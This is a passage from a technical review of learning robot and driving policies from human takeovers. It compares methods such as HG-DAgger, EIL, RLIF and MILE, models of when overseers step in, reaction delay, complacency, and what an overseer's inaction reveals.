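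They then compared whole demonstrations, takeovers triggered by failure, and takeovers timed by their own gate. For each task, they changed one thing about the setting, such as an object's position, and marked by hand the part of the task that the change affected. This let them calculate how much of the expert's recorded effort was on target, meaning within that part and close to a successful reference run. Three of the results for π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, are these, with success first and the on-target share in brackets:

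| Task variant | Whole demonstrations | Takeover after failure | Timed takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackCube-Green | 49% (49%) | 29% (24%) | 81% (88%) |
| OpenDrawer-Pose | 42% (25%) | 35% (13%) | 66% (37%) |
| PickPlane | 0% (27%) | 63% (60%) | 81% (72%) |

Takeovers after failure did worse than whole demonstrations in 12 of 15 combinations of task and model, and timed takeovers gave the highest success in 13 of the 15. The on-target share tended to rise with success (average rank correlation 0.72), but each correlation uses only four methods.

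These comparisons used a program as the expert and a fixed failure rule instead of human judgement. On a real robot plugging in a cable, takeovers chosen by a person did better than whole demonstrations but worse than timed takeovers. Zhao and colleagues observed that late takeovers in the cable task forced the expert to realign the connector and try again. The point at which a takeover comes too late therefore depends on the task and on the person watching.

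People tend to wait for visible trouble before taking over. In a study of eight participants, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the robot had made less progress just before a takeover than at other times, which suggests that people stepped in when it stalled. The human's action was better than the robot's in between 51.8% and 69.9% of corrections, judged by the Q-values of a fully trained reference policy, so a learner that copies every correction will often copy actions that are no better than its own.

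Tang and Zhi (2026) argue in *AutoIntervene* that operators often keep control after the robot has recovered, which adds examples of things it can already do and makes corrections a smaller share of the data. Their automatic gate returns control once the robot's proposed movements again resemble those in successful runs. After two rounds on seven two-armed tasks, policies trained with this gate succeeded in 80.0% of trials on average, using 123 seconds of operator control per task. When operators decided for themselves, the figures were 68.6% and 180 seconds. The gate also chose when takeovers began, so the improvement cannot be attributed only to when they ended.

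Both teams kept takeovers only from successful episodes. This adds to the selection bias, because the training set excludes situations from which the expert could not rescue the robot.

### A sample that moves with the policy

Retraining changes where the agent fails, so the next round of takeovers comes from different situations. Suppose training on the first 38 takeovers cuts the car's error rate near the edge from 40% to 4%, while the mid-road rate stays at 2% and the time spent in each zone doesn't change. Over the next 1,000 steps, the car makes an average of 22 errors, 18 of them in mid-road. The overseer takes over an average of 5.4 times, 3.6 of them near the edge.

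If the team pools the two rounds, 92% of the takeovers are still from near the edge, although 82% of the car's current errors happen in the middle of the road. Seven-eighths of the pooled data corrects a policy no longer in use. Takeovers have fallen by 86% but errors by only 62%, so counting takeovers would overestimate progress.

DAgger also pools data from many past policies, but its newest round always contains a full sample of what the current policy encounters. When data is collected only at takeovers, the newest round shrinks as the policy improves.

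Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, measured a shift of this sort over four rounds of a simulated assembly task. They divided what operators did during takeovers into going back, which meant returning the robot to a familiar earlier position, and continuing the task from where it was. When operators had no instructions about which to do, steps spent continuing outnumbered steps spent going back by three to one in some data and ten to one in other data. The share spent going back fell sharply in later rounds, and the total number of takeover steps also fell. The later data would therefore give a policy few examples of how to back out of a failed attempt and retry.

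In response, they gave operators two rules. The first was to begin each takeover by going back and then complete the current part of the task, which kept the ratio between 1:1 and 1:2. The second was to end the episode as soon as the takeover was over, because they reasoned that any later states would result partly from the human's work and the robot might never reach them in the same way by itself. In the simulated task, stopping there gave better results for the amount of data than letting the robot continue.

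Discarding the robot's own steps can make the drift worse. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that a policy trained without those steps may change greatly from one round to the next, even in situations it used to handle, and then fail in new places. The takeovers already collected contain little information about those new failures.

The same problem affects automatic rescuers. *UniIntervene++* (2026) compares an adaptive system with the earlier UniIntervene, whose recovery behaviour was learned in advance and then frozen. Across five real-robot tasks, people had to control the robot for 18.84% of training steps with the earlier system and 0.77% with the adaptive one. *UniIntervene++* suggests that the frozen behaviour did not cover all the failures the changing policy reached.

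Tang and Zhi limit the influence of old data by fixing its share of the training examples. In every round, a third of the examples come from the newest takeovers, however few there are, and the rest come from everything collected earlier. This keeps the latest failures from being diluted as old data accumulates, but the data still lacks the errors that the overseer missed.

### Why takeovers are efficient

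The concentration that distorts the sample also reduces the number of labels the expert has to provide. If an expert labelled all 1,000 steps of the first two-zone log, only 58 labels, or about one in 17, would correct an actual error, whereas every label from a takeover does. Obtaining 36 labels near the edge takes about 38 steps of human control, compared with 360 labels if the expert labels every step. In the simulated driving experiments of Spencer and colleagues, HG-DAgger likewise reached similar performance to DAgger with a similar number of steps but fewer expert labels.

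The saving is largest where a task has bottlenecks, which Mandlekar and colleagues define as regions that require a precise sequence of actions. For example, a robot can deviate slightly while carrying a pod to a coffee machine without harm, but a slightly misaligned pod hits the machine's rim. People tended to take over when the robot struggled to enter a bottleneck and to return control once it was through. The takeovers therefore recorded both where the task was difficult and how to get past the difficulty. Policies trained on data from their system outperformed policies trained on the same number of samples from full demonstrations.

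Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, make a similar argument about a simulated robot that fits windows into openings with two millimetres to spare on each side. Most failures occur when the window touches the frame and jams. Takeovers bias the data towards these moments, and Jin and colleagues think this bias makes the data valuable, because a robot exploring alone would rarely discover how to pull back, pivot and reinsert the window. Their robot reached 100% success after three hours of training with 12 to 15 minutes of installer supervision. It also learned from demonstrations and from a reward for seating the window correctly, so the takeovers did not have to teach it the whole task.

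The comparisons on real robots also began with policies that had already learned the routine parts from demonstrations. Tang and Zhi started with policies trained on 30 demonstrations per task, which had an average success rate of 30.9%. Adding ten full demonstrations, about 466 seconds of recording, raised the rate to 56.0%. Adding two rounds of human takeovers instead raised it to 68.6% with 180 seconds of recording. On three of the seven tasks, however, the extra demonstrations did better by one or two trials out of 25.

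Hu and colleagues found the same pattern when their robot put a shirt on a hanger. Even ordinary takeovers, without the rules about going back, improved the policy more than the same amount of full demonstrations. With the rules, the policy succeeded 78.3% of the time using five hours of data in total. An earlier system reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations, but it used a different robot and policy, so only part of that gap can be credited to the takeovers.

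## Modelling the decision to take over as a threshold on value

The two-zone example takes as given how often the overseer stops an error, but for a real person these probabilities are unknown. Correcting takeover data for selection, or testing a learning method on simulated overseers before recruiting real ones, therefore requires a model of them. Most models assume that people have a threshold on value and take control when the agent's behaviour looks bad enough. The models differ in what the person compares that behaviour with and how far back the person looks.

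### A region of good-enough behaviour

In EIL, Spencer and colleagues assume that the expert considers some state-action pairs good enough. While the robot stays inside this region, called G, the expert does nothing, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as the robot leaves G, the expert takes over and steers it back.

The learner represents G by a score Q(s, a), where lower is better, and a threshold B. The log then supplies three kinds of constraint:

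- Q(s, a) ≤ B for steps well before a takeover, which the expert let pass.
- Q(s, a) > B for the last steps before a takeover.
- Q(s, aₕ) < Q(s, a′) for each step of the takeover, where aₕ is the human's action and a′ is any other action.

Training penalises each violation in proportion to its size. If B is 0, a step just before a takeover that scores −0.3 incurs a penalty of 0.3, and one that scores +0.2 incurs none. Unlike an ordinary Q-value, the score does not have to equal an expected sum of future costs. Spencer and colleagues set B to zero and consider its exact value unimportant, because adding the same constant to B and to every score leaves the penalties unchanged.

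A hyperparameter determines how many steps before a takeover count as bad. In the five-step log at the start, setting it to one would mark only step 2, where the car was drifting towards the wall. Setting it to two would also mark step 1, where the car was driving straight with 90 cm to spare. Spencer and colleagues chose 15 steps for their small car because its controller planned 15 steps ahead, so a bad manoeuvre had usually been in its plan for about that long. They thought the driver's reaction time mattered less because it was much shorter. A second hyperparameter can also mark the start of the takeover as bad, since the car may still be in trouble then, but they set this one to zero for a skilled driver.

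Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues had presented EIL at a robotics conference in 2020. In the public reviews of that version, one reviewer doubted that real people take over as soon as the robot leaves G, because people are inconsistent and their idea of good enough changes over time. Another noticed that if an expert passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the third constraint requires each side to score better than the other.

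### Comparing the agent's action with the human's

EIL's threshold applies to the agent's behaviour by itself. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, instead compared the agent's action with the one the human would take:

P(takeover | s) = β if Q_ref(s, human's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

The human judges both actions with a reference value function, Q_ref, where higher values are better. With β = 0.95, the human takes over 95% of the time when their own action is better by more than the intervention threshold δ, and 5% of the time otherwise. Q_ref is separate from the human's skill, because people can often recognise a bad move without being able to make a good one.

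The two rules disagree when no action can help. If a car is going to hit the wall whatever anyone does, its behaviour is outside G and EIL predicts a takeover. Under the RLIF rule, the human's action has no advantage over the car's, so the chance of a takeover is 5%.

In their simulations, Luo and colleagues used a relative threshold: the simulated human was likely to take over when the value of the agent's action was less than 97% of the value of the human's. If success earns a reward of 1 at the end of the task and γ is 0.99, each wasted step reduces the value by 1%, so the agent's action crosses the threshold when it delays success by more than three steps.

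RLIF trains the agent to avoid takeovers by giving a reward of −1 to the step just before each one and 0 to all other steps. This should work best if the timing of takeovers carries information about value, and Luo and colleagues tested that by also making the simulated human take over at random. The walking scores below are percentages of a reference expert's score, and the pen scores are success rates at turning a pen in a robotic hand:

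| Task | Simulated human's skill | Value-based takeovers | Random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 110% | 109 | 107 |
| Walking | 70% | 100 | 76 |
| Walking | 20% | 103 | 19 |
| Pen | 90% | 88 | 43 |
| Pen | 40% | 81 | 34 |
| Pen | 10% | 64 | 28 |

Random timing did almost no harm when a highly skilled human supervised the walking task, but ruined the result when the human was poor at it. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the agent's steps, so even random takeovers encourage the agent to act like the human, which helps only if the human is good. The comparison mixes timing with frequency, because value-based takeovers became rarer as the agent improved and random ones did not.

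The quality of the human's judgement also mattered. With the least skilled walker supervising, the agent's score fell from 103 to 67 and then to 34 as Luo and colleagues replaced the reference value function with worse ones. The most skilled walker with the worst value function produced an average of 79, so it was a worse supervisor on this task than the least skilled walker with the reference value function, although its results varied greatly between runs.

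Their analysis also bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the optimum. The bound includes the term δε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how often the policy departs from the actions of the human or of the reference policy. With δ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this term is 0.1. Doubling δ, which makes the threshold laxer, doubles the term.

All of this assumes that overseers follow the rule, and Luo and colleagues acknowledged that real people may not. They also had a person supervise a real robot arm. After six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes, the arm inserted a peg successfully in all 20 trials. The person's timing was evidently informative enough for the method, but timing based on many other rules could have been too.

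### Comparing it with what the human expects

A person watching a robot usually cannot see its next action in advance. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) therefore assumes that people act on what they expect the robot to do. In its example, a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar on the edge of a kitchen counter. An onlooker who expects the robot to hit the jar will probably step in, but would be less likely to if the jar were plastic.

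If the human would take action aₕ, the chance of a takeover is

P(takeover | s, aₕ) = Φ([Q(s, aₕ) − E Q(s, a′) − c] / σ).

E Q(s, a′) is the average value of the actions the human expects from the robot, c is the effort of stepping in, and σ is the amount of noise in the decision. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The decision to take over therefore follows a probit model. The human is also a slightly noisy expert who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a).

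In a numerical example, the car is 30 cm from the wall and the human would steer left. The example uses invented values, with c = 3 and σ = 1, the settings that Korkmaz and Bıyık used for a simulated lunar lander.

| Situation | Value of left | Value of straight on | Human expects left | Value gap | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard wall | 5 | 0 | 20% of the time | 4 | Φ(1) = 84% |
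| Hard wall, trusting human | 5 | 0 | 80% of the time | 1 | Φ(−2) = 2% |
| Padded wall | 5 | 4 | 20% of the time | 0.8 | Φ(−2.2) = 1% |

In the first row, the human expects a value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1 from the car, which is 4 less than the value of steering left. The danger is the same in the second row, but the human trusts the car and almost never steps in. If that trust is misplaced, the human is wrong not to take over, and nothing in the log distinguishes this mistake from approval.

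MILE trains two neural networks, one for the human's policy and one for what the human expects the robot to do. It does not need a separate value function, because the human chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q. The difference in value between two actions therefore equals the difference in their log probabilities, which can be computed from the policy network.

### What takeovers can identify

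In MILE, the chance of a takeover depends only on how far the gap in value exceeds the effort c, relative to the noise σ. A gap of 4 with c = 3 and σ = 1 gives 84%, as do a gap of 8 with c = 6 and σ = 2 and a gap of 10 with c = 9 and σ = 1. Takeover frequencies alone therefore cannot show whether a reluctant overseer saw a serious error or an eager overseer saw a mild one.

Korkmaz and Bıyık set c and σ by hand for each task. The last column below is Φ(−c/σ), the chance of a takeover that these settings imply when the human expects the robot's action to be exactly as good as their own:

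| Task | c | σ | Chance with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 3 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Pressing a button | 150 | 200 | 23% |
| Opening a drawer | 60 | 75 | 21% |
| Inserting a peg | 75 | 175 | 33% |
| Inserting a block (real robot) | 70 | 100 | 24% |

Log-probabilities have different scales in different policies, and the settings compensate for that, so these numbers don't mean that interrupting a button press takes 50 times more effort than interrupting a lunar landing. In the simulations, Korkmaz and Bıyık also tuned c to keep the share of human control below 30%, so the fitted "effort" is partly a way to control how often takeovers happen.

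The human's corrections give some information about the scale of Q, but only if the assumption about how people choose actions is right. If people choose each action with probability proportional to exp Q, someone who nearly always picks the same action must value it much more than the others.

The other two models constrain the values even less. Under the RLIF rule, a gap just above δ and a very large gap both produce a takeover 95% of the time. EIL learns only which side of B a step belongs on. Its published penalties do not require any margin, so with B = 0 a score of exactly zero for every action would incur no penalty, and the solution depends on where training starts.

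Even perfect knowledge of the gate may not be enough to infer the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* measures how informative an overseer is by how much true reward differs among all the policies that cause the fewest possible takeovers. If the overseer interrupts every departure from a single optimal policy, only that policy qualifies and the difference is zero, but if the overseer reacts only to one dangerous action in one state, many policies qualify, including useless ones.

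### Ten people and a wooden block

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested their model's predictions with ten people who supervised a real robot arm as it tried to push an octagonal block through a matching hole. Each person first watched three of the robot's attempts to get a sense of its ability. In one part of the study they supervised five attempts before the robot was retrained, and in the other, two attempts in each of five rounds. They received no instructions on how often to step in, and the takeover rate was around 30–40%.

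MILE predicted the takeovers better than a rule that always predicted no takeover and a neural network trained on the earlier rounds. Both are weak baselines, since the constant prediction is right 60–70% of the time at that takeover rate and the network had only a few attempts to learn from. The study did not compare MILE with RLIF's rule or with a version of MILE that left out the human's expectations, so the results support the model as a whole but don't show which parts of it are correct.

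Korkmaz and Bıyık also pointed out that their model considers only the current state, whereas a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers. In practice, they also gave the robot's networks the three previous states, but that is still a very short history.

### Stalled progress in human data

Teegavarapu and colleagues challenged the idea that people react to the current action at all. Eight participants, all familiar with operating robots remotely, each supervised three simulated tasks, giving 24 training runs. The team then trained a reference critic for each task to estimate, at every step, V*(s), the value of the state if the robot acted optimally from then on, and Q*(s, a), the value of taking action a and then acting optimally.

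If people followed RLIF's rule, the robot's action should look worse at takeovers than at other times. Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the Q* of the robot's action by the Q* of the best action, and found nearly the same ratio in both cases. But progress over the last k steps, V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ), was lower before takeovers for every participant and every task.

They turned this finding into a model of the gate:

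P(takeover) = p₁ if V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ) < d, and p₂ otherwise.

With one setting for all people and tasks, the window and threshold that best predicted human takeovers were k = 9 and d = −0.158, with p₁ = 0.599 and p₂ = 0.377. Because the threshold is negative, a robot that stands still does not cross it. The robot's value has to fall, and it has to do so within nine steps. If success is worth 1 and γ is 0.99, a fall from 0.60 to 0.44 puts the robot about 30 steps further from its goal. Dropping an object could cause such a fall within nine steps, but hesitating could not. "Stalled" therefore describes the human data better than it describes the fitted rule.

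On held-out human data, the model made better predictions than the alternatives. Precision is the share of flagged steps at which a person took over, and recall is the share of takeovers that the model flagged:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Value of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

A step flagged for poor progress was about twice as likely as a random step to be a takeover. Still, more than four in five flags were false alarms, and the value of the current action also predicted takeovers better than chance. The test may overstate the progress model's accuracy, because Teegavarapu and colleagues describe using held-out human data for both tuning and testing. The two probabilities may also be unrealistic. If the simulated overseer makes a new decision at every step, p₂ = 0.377 means that it takes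 over within three steps on average even when the robot is doing well, whereas the people took over at only 8.4% of steps.

The team also tested whether simulated overseers lead to the same conclusions about learning algorithms as real people. Four people supervised six algorithms on two simulated tasks, and the team ranked the algorithms by their final success rates. Simulated overseers that followed the progress model produced the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 1.0. The other two models gave different rankings. One algorithm did better when takeovers were random, and HG-DAgger did better when they depended on the current action. A researcher who simulates overseers with the wrong model of the gate could therefore choose the wrong algorithm.

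Two random orderings of six items would match perfectly only 1 time in 720, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But the human ranking comes from four people, two of the six algorithms are versions of the team's own method, and swapping two neighbours in the ranking would have reduced the correlation to 0.94. Ranking the algorithms correctly is also different from predicting individual takeovers, which the model does only modestly well.

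The instructions may also have influenced the main finding. The team reports that participants took over when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were told to do so, the link between takeovers and progress partly reflects people following instructions.

The same data fits poorly with models that treat the human as a nearly optimal expert. Judged by the reference critic, actions during takeovers led to paths to the goal that were on average 3.16 times as long as those from the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than it began. Some people also preferred a different solution from the one the robot was learning, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. These results are easier to reconcile with RLIF's rule, which allows for a human who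 acts badly but judges well, than with MILE's link between value and choice.

### Whether one action's value can reveal a mistake

The ratio of Q-values may fail to detect most bad actions. Q* is the expected return if the robot acts perfectly after the action in question, so a mistake lowers it only by as much as the time needed to undo the mistake. With γ = 0.99, an action that wastes three steps has a ratio of 0.97, and one that wastes ten has a ratio of 0.90. A robot that stands still has a ratio of 0.99 at every step. The errors of a learned critic can easily hide differences this small. Only mistakes that are hard to undo, such as knocking an object out of reach, lower the ratio much.

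Progress adds these small losses together. In a task with predictable dynamics and a reward only at the end, the two measures are linked exactly:

log V*(sₜ) − log V*(sₜ₋ₖ) = k · log(1/γ) + the sum of log[Q*(s, a) / V*(s)] over the k steps.

The first term on the right is the progress a perfect robot would make, and the second subtracts the value each action lost. After nine steps of standing still, a robot's state is worth about 9% less than it would have been after nine perfect steps, although no single action lost more than 1%.

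On this interpretation, the human data is consistent with a threshold on value. It suggests that the threshold applies to losses accumulated over about a second of behaviour, and that a model with no memory will miss most of these losses. MILE and RLIF could both account for this by comparing stretches of behaviour instead of single actions.

### Reaction delay

Slow reactions could produce the same pattern. Suppose a person responds to one bad action but needs half a second to grab the controls. The real robot in the RLIF experiments ran at ten steps per second, so the takeover would start five steps after the mistake. The action at that moment could be good, while a nine-step window would still include the bad one. Teegavarapu and colleagues note that human corrections can lag behind the agent's behaviour, but their comparison does not separate delay from a judgement about progress. Plotting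 action values against the number of steps before the takeover might separate them. A delayed reaction should produce a dip at a fairly constant number of steps before the takeover, while a judgement about progress should produce small losses spread over the whole window.

Delay also affects how a method should use the data. With a five-step delay, RLIF's penalty of −1 falls on an action that did not cause the takeover, so the learner has to trace the penalty back to the mistake. EIL's window covers the mistake but also marks several harmless steps as bad. According to Spencer and colleagues, Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020) trained only on the human's part of the log, as HG-DAgger does, but used a hierarchical policy built around sub-goals to account for the human's reaction time.

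Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, built delay into the gate by having the expert take over when the errors of the last w steps add up to more than a threshold. A large error triggers a takeover at once, while small ones have to accumulate. A distracted expert has a higher threshold and so steps in later. Distraction and tolerance are therefore indistinguishable in this model, since a strict but distracted expert can have the same threshold as a tolerant but attentive one.

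People supervising a car in the driving simulator sometimes took over late without being prompted to delay. Sometimes they did not react in time, and sometimes they saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the car would correct it. In some cases they took over too late to prevent a crash.

To measure the effect of delay alone, Zhu and colleagues used a simulated humanoid robot with a program as its expert. They trained HG-DAgger on equally large sets of expert data that differed in the average delay:

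| Delay | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 |
| Average | 3,714 |
| High | 3,343 |

The result agrees with the cost of late takeovers in the cable-plugging experiment described earlier.

Delay in taking over can harm EIL more than HG-DAgger because EIL also learns from the steps before a takeover. On a simulated four-lane highway, Zhu and colleagues found that EIL worked badly whether they marked all of the last 30 steps as bad or only a few of them, with the rest marked as good. They settled on treating only steps outside the 30-step window as good. Even then, every EIL run ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% of HG-DAgger runs. On a roundabout, however, EIL had fewer of these failures than HG-DAgger, 30% against 36%, so delay does not always cancel EIL's advantage.

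In their own method, the expert rates afterwards how late each takeover was, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to a crash that had already become unavoidable. The method uses these ratings to compare stretches of driving. If one stretch ended in a takeover and another did not, and the threshold was at least as high in the first, the first must contain more error. The method learns a cost for each action from many such comparisons and trains the policy to avoid high-cost actions. On the highway, this reduced the failure rate to 34%, or to 58% when the team replaced the experts' ratings with rough labels.

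With the comparisons alone, the failure rate was 99%. To set the scale, Zhu and colleagues had to add random noise to the expert's actions and train the cost function to return the size of that noise. Their result is a practical example of the identification problem, because knowing which of two stretches of driving is worse does not determine how much worse it is.

### Losing patience after repeated failures

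People may also take over because waiting has changed their opinion of the agent. *When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) models a parent watching a child attempt a task, such as opening a box. The parent does not know p, the child's chance of succeeding in any given second. Their belief about p is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, whose average is a/(a + b), and each failure adds 1 to b. Each second of waiting reduces the total reward. The reward for the child's own success is larger than the reward for a takeover, because success includes learning and a sense of achievement.

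The parent compares the reward for taking over now with the expected reward for letting the child continue. Since each failure lowers the estimate of p, the solution is a simple rule. The parent takes over as soon as

a/(a + b) < cost of waiting one second / (reward for the child's success − reward for a takeover).

Suppose a = 1 and b = 9, so that the parent initially puts the chance of success at 10% per second. If the penalty for waiting is 0.5 and the difference in rewards is 10, the threshold is 5%, and the parent takes over after 11 failures. If the parent values learning more, so that the difference is 20, the threshold falls to 2.5% and the parent takes over after 31 failures. For a child whose real chance of success is 5% per second, the probability of a takeover drops from 57% to 20%.

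This can happen without the child's behaviour getting worse. The eleventh failed attempt can look exactly like the first, so a model based only on the current state and action would miss the reason for the takeover. The decision rule is still a threshold, but on the parent's belief about the child's ability. The usual identification problem also remains, because doubling the cost of waiting and both rewards leaves every decision unchanged.

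Shachnai and colleagues compared the model with the behaviour of 60 parents as their four- and five-year-olds put on unfamiliar hockey clothes, a job with 11 parts. Parents took over more often on the parts that children generally found slow, and less often if they rated their child as skilled or had read that dressing helps children learn. The full model reproduced this pattern, while versions without the parent's beliefs or the difficulty of the task did not.

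The match was qualitative and concerned how often parents took over, not exactly when. Parents rated their child's skill after the session, so having had to help may have lowered the rating. It is still unclear whether people lose patience with robots in the same way, although Teegavarapu and colleagues cite the parental model as consistent with their data.

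## What it shows when the overseer does not step in

In the parenting example, a learner that counted the child's first ten failed attempts as approved would be wrong about all of them. In EIL, Spencer and colleagues still treat most uninterrupted steps as good enough, and Korkmaz and Bıyık make a similar argument for MILE. Doing so is attractive because uninterrupted steps make up most of a log (962 of every 1,000 in the two-zone example) and take no extra work from the overseer.

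### Bayes' rule for an uninterrupted step

Bayes' rule gives the strength of this evidence. Let e be the chance that the agent errs in a given situation, q the chance that the overseer stops an error there (the catch rate), and f the chance that the overseer interrupts a correct action. Then

P(error | no takeover) = e(1 − q) / [e(1 − q) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

In the two-zone example, f is zero and the results are:

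| | Mid-road | Near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, e | 2% | 40% |
| Catch rate, q | 10% | 90% |
| Calculation | 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.98) | 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.60) |
| Chance of error if nobody steps in | 1.8% | 6.25% |

When the overseer does not take over near the edge, the chance that the agent has made an error falls from 40% to 6.25%. In the middle of the road, it falls only from 2% to 1.8%, because the overseer misses nine in ten errors there. Uninterrupted mid-road steps are mostly correct, but only because the agent seldom errs there.

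The lack of a takeover multiplies the odds of an error by (1 − q)/(1 − f), where q is the probability that the overseer takes over after an error and f is the probability after a correct action. This factor is 0.1 near the edge of the road and 0.9 in the middle. The lack of a takeover is therefore evidence of a correct action only to the extent that the overseer would have caught an error. If an overseer interrupts correct actions as often as errors, the factor is 1 and the lack of a takeover is not evidence either way.

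A learner that counts every uninterrupted step as approval gets conflicting feedback about the same mistake. The mistake counts as approved 90% of the time in the middle of the road but only 10% of the time near the edge.

A real overseer's inaction at a single step can be very weak evidence that the robot is doing well. The precision and recall that Teegavarapu and colleagues reported imply that their progress model flagged poor progress at about 29% of all steps and about 26% of the steps where nobody took over. Knowing that nobody took over at a given step therefore barely changed the chance that the robot was making poor progress.

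Longer stretches without a takeover can provide more evidence that the agent made no error, but only if the overseer gets a new chance to notice an error at each step. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of starting a mid-road error that lasts ten steps. If the overseer has an independent 10% chance of catching it at every step, ten steps without a takeover lower the chance of an error to 0.7%. But if the overseer watches one stretch in ten and ignores the other nine, the chance after ten steps without a takeover is still 1.8%.

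### Why overseers leave a failing agent in charge

Much of the evidence on missed errors comes from research on people who monitor automation. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* describes experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulator. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at noticing the system's failures.

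According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects experts as well as novices. The catch rate may therefore fall as a learning agent improves. Suppose training cuts the error rate near the edge to 4%. With a catch rate of 90%, 0.4% of uninterrupted steps there would be wrong. If long stretches of good driving have lowered the catch rate to 50%, 2% would be wrong. Takeovers near the edge would also fall from 3.6 to 2 per 1,000 steps, which could be mistaken for further progress by the agent.

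The mechanism is less certain. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people could not sustain effective attention for hours at a time, which would lower the catch rate no matter how good the agent was. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found no link between more reliable automation and more mind wandering in 16 volunteers, but a sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect.

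Even an overseer who is looking at the problem may not react. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports test-track experiments in which people supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes, after which the vehicle ahead changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes. An eye tracker would have recorded these drivers as attentive, so gaze data alone cannot show that an overseer who did not step in approved of what the system was doing.

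Trust seems to have been part of the reason. Drivers in this test who had more trust in the car tended to respond later or not at all, and everyone who crashed was in the high-trust group. MILE predicts this kind of effect, as in the earlier example where trust cut the chance of a takeover from 84% to 2%.

MILE's assumptions also weaken the claim that inaction means the human approves of the robot's action. In MILE, the human reacts to the action they expect the robot to take, so inaction is evidence about the robot's actual action only to the extent that the human predicts it correctly.

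Effort also lowers the catch rate. With the settings that Korkmaz and Bıyık used for the lunar lander, a person who sees a value gap of 2 intervenes only 16% of the time, because the effort of intervening is set at 3. Watching takes effort too, and *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes monitoring models in which people check information more or less often depending on its expected value and the effort of getting it.

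Some overseers have noticed the problem but are waiting to see whether the car will correct itself, as some drivers did in Zhu and colleagues' simulator. Others have started to react but have not yet reached the controls. EIL allows for both delays by marking a window of steps before each takeover as bad. But if the car recovers before the overseer takes over, EIL marks the whole swerve as good.

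Finally, an action may look harmless until its consequences appear, like the wrong first turn in the counterexample by Spencer and colleagues. Similarly, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, found that people supervising an agent that operates websites often did not mention a preference, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, until they saw the agent acting against it. They also sometimes stopped the agent before it made a mistake, particularly when an earlier error had forced them to repeat a task, presumably after letting the same steps pass the first time.

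### Inferring what a trainer's silence means

Silence can also be a sign of disapproval. A dog trainer who rewards good behaviour with treats and never punishes bad behaviour signals a mistake by withholding the treat. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built a model in which the meaning of silence depends on the trainer's habits. The trainer first judges whether the agent's action was correct, and is mistaken with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action that seems correct and μ₋ after one that seems wrong. Therefore

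P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋.

Suppose a trainer misjudges 5% of actions (ε = 0.05), rewards 90% of those that seem correct, and punishes 10% of those that seem wrong. The trainer then stays silent after 10% of actions that seem correct (μ₊ = 0.1) and 90% of those that seem wrong (μ₋ = 0.9), which works out to 14% of actions that are correct and 86% of those that are wrong. If the reward and punishment rates are swapped, so are these last two percentages. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence gives no information about whether an action was correct.

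An overseer who can respond only by taking over, and never interrupts a correct action, has μ₊ = 1 and μ₋ = 1 − q. The two-zone overseer therefore behaves like a trainer who punishes near the edge and rarely responds in the middle of the road.

Loftin and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to chase away rats approaching from different sides of the screen. Participants could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The team classified each session by whether the person responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the wrong ones:

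| Habit | Volunteers, two studies | Paid online workers, three studies |
|---|---|---|
| Usually responded to both | 93 | 446 |
| Mainly rewarded | 125 | 59 |
| Mainly punished | 6 | 4 |
| Seldom responded | 3 | 10 |

The team recruited some volunteers with dog-training experience, which probably explains part of the difference between the columns. In both groups, very few people trained in a way that makes silence a sign of approval. These trainers had a reward button, so the proportions do not apply to people who can only take over. The results still show that a learner needs evidence about the trainer before it interprets silence.

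The team's algorithm, I-SABL, gathers that evidence during training. It starts from situations where rewards and punishments have already made the correct action fairly clear, and estimates how often the trainer was silent after correct and wrong actions there. It then uses these estimates to interpret silence elsewhere. In a simulated grid world with 192 possible target behaviours, the average number of steps needed to identify the right one was:

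| How the learner treated silence | Trainer mainly rewards | Trainer mainly punishes |
|---|---|---|
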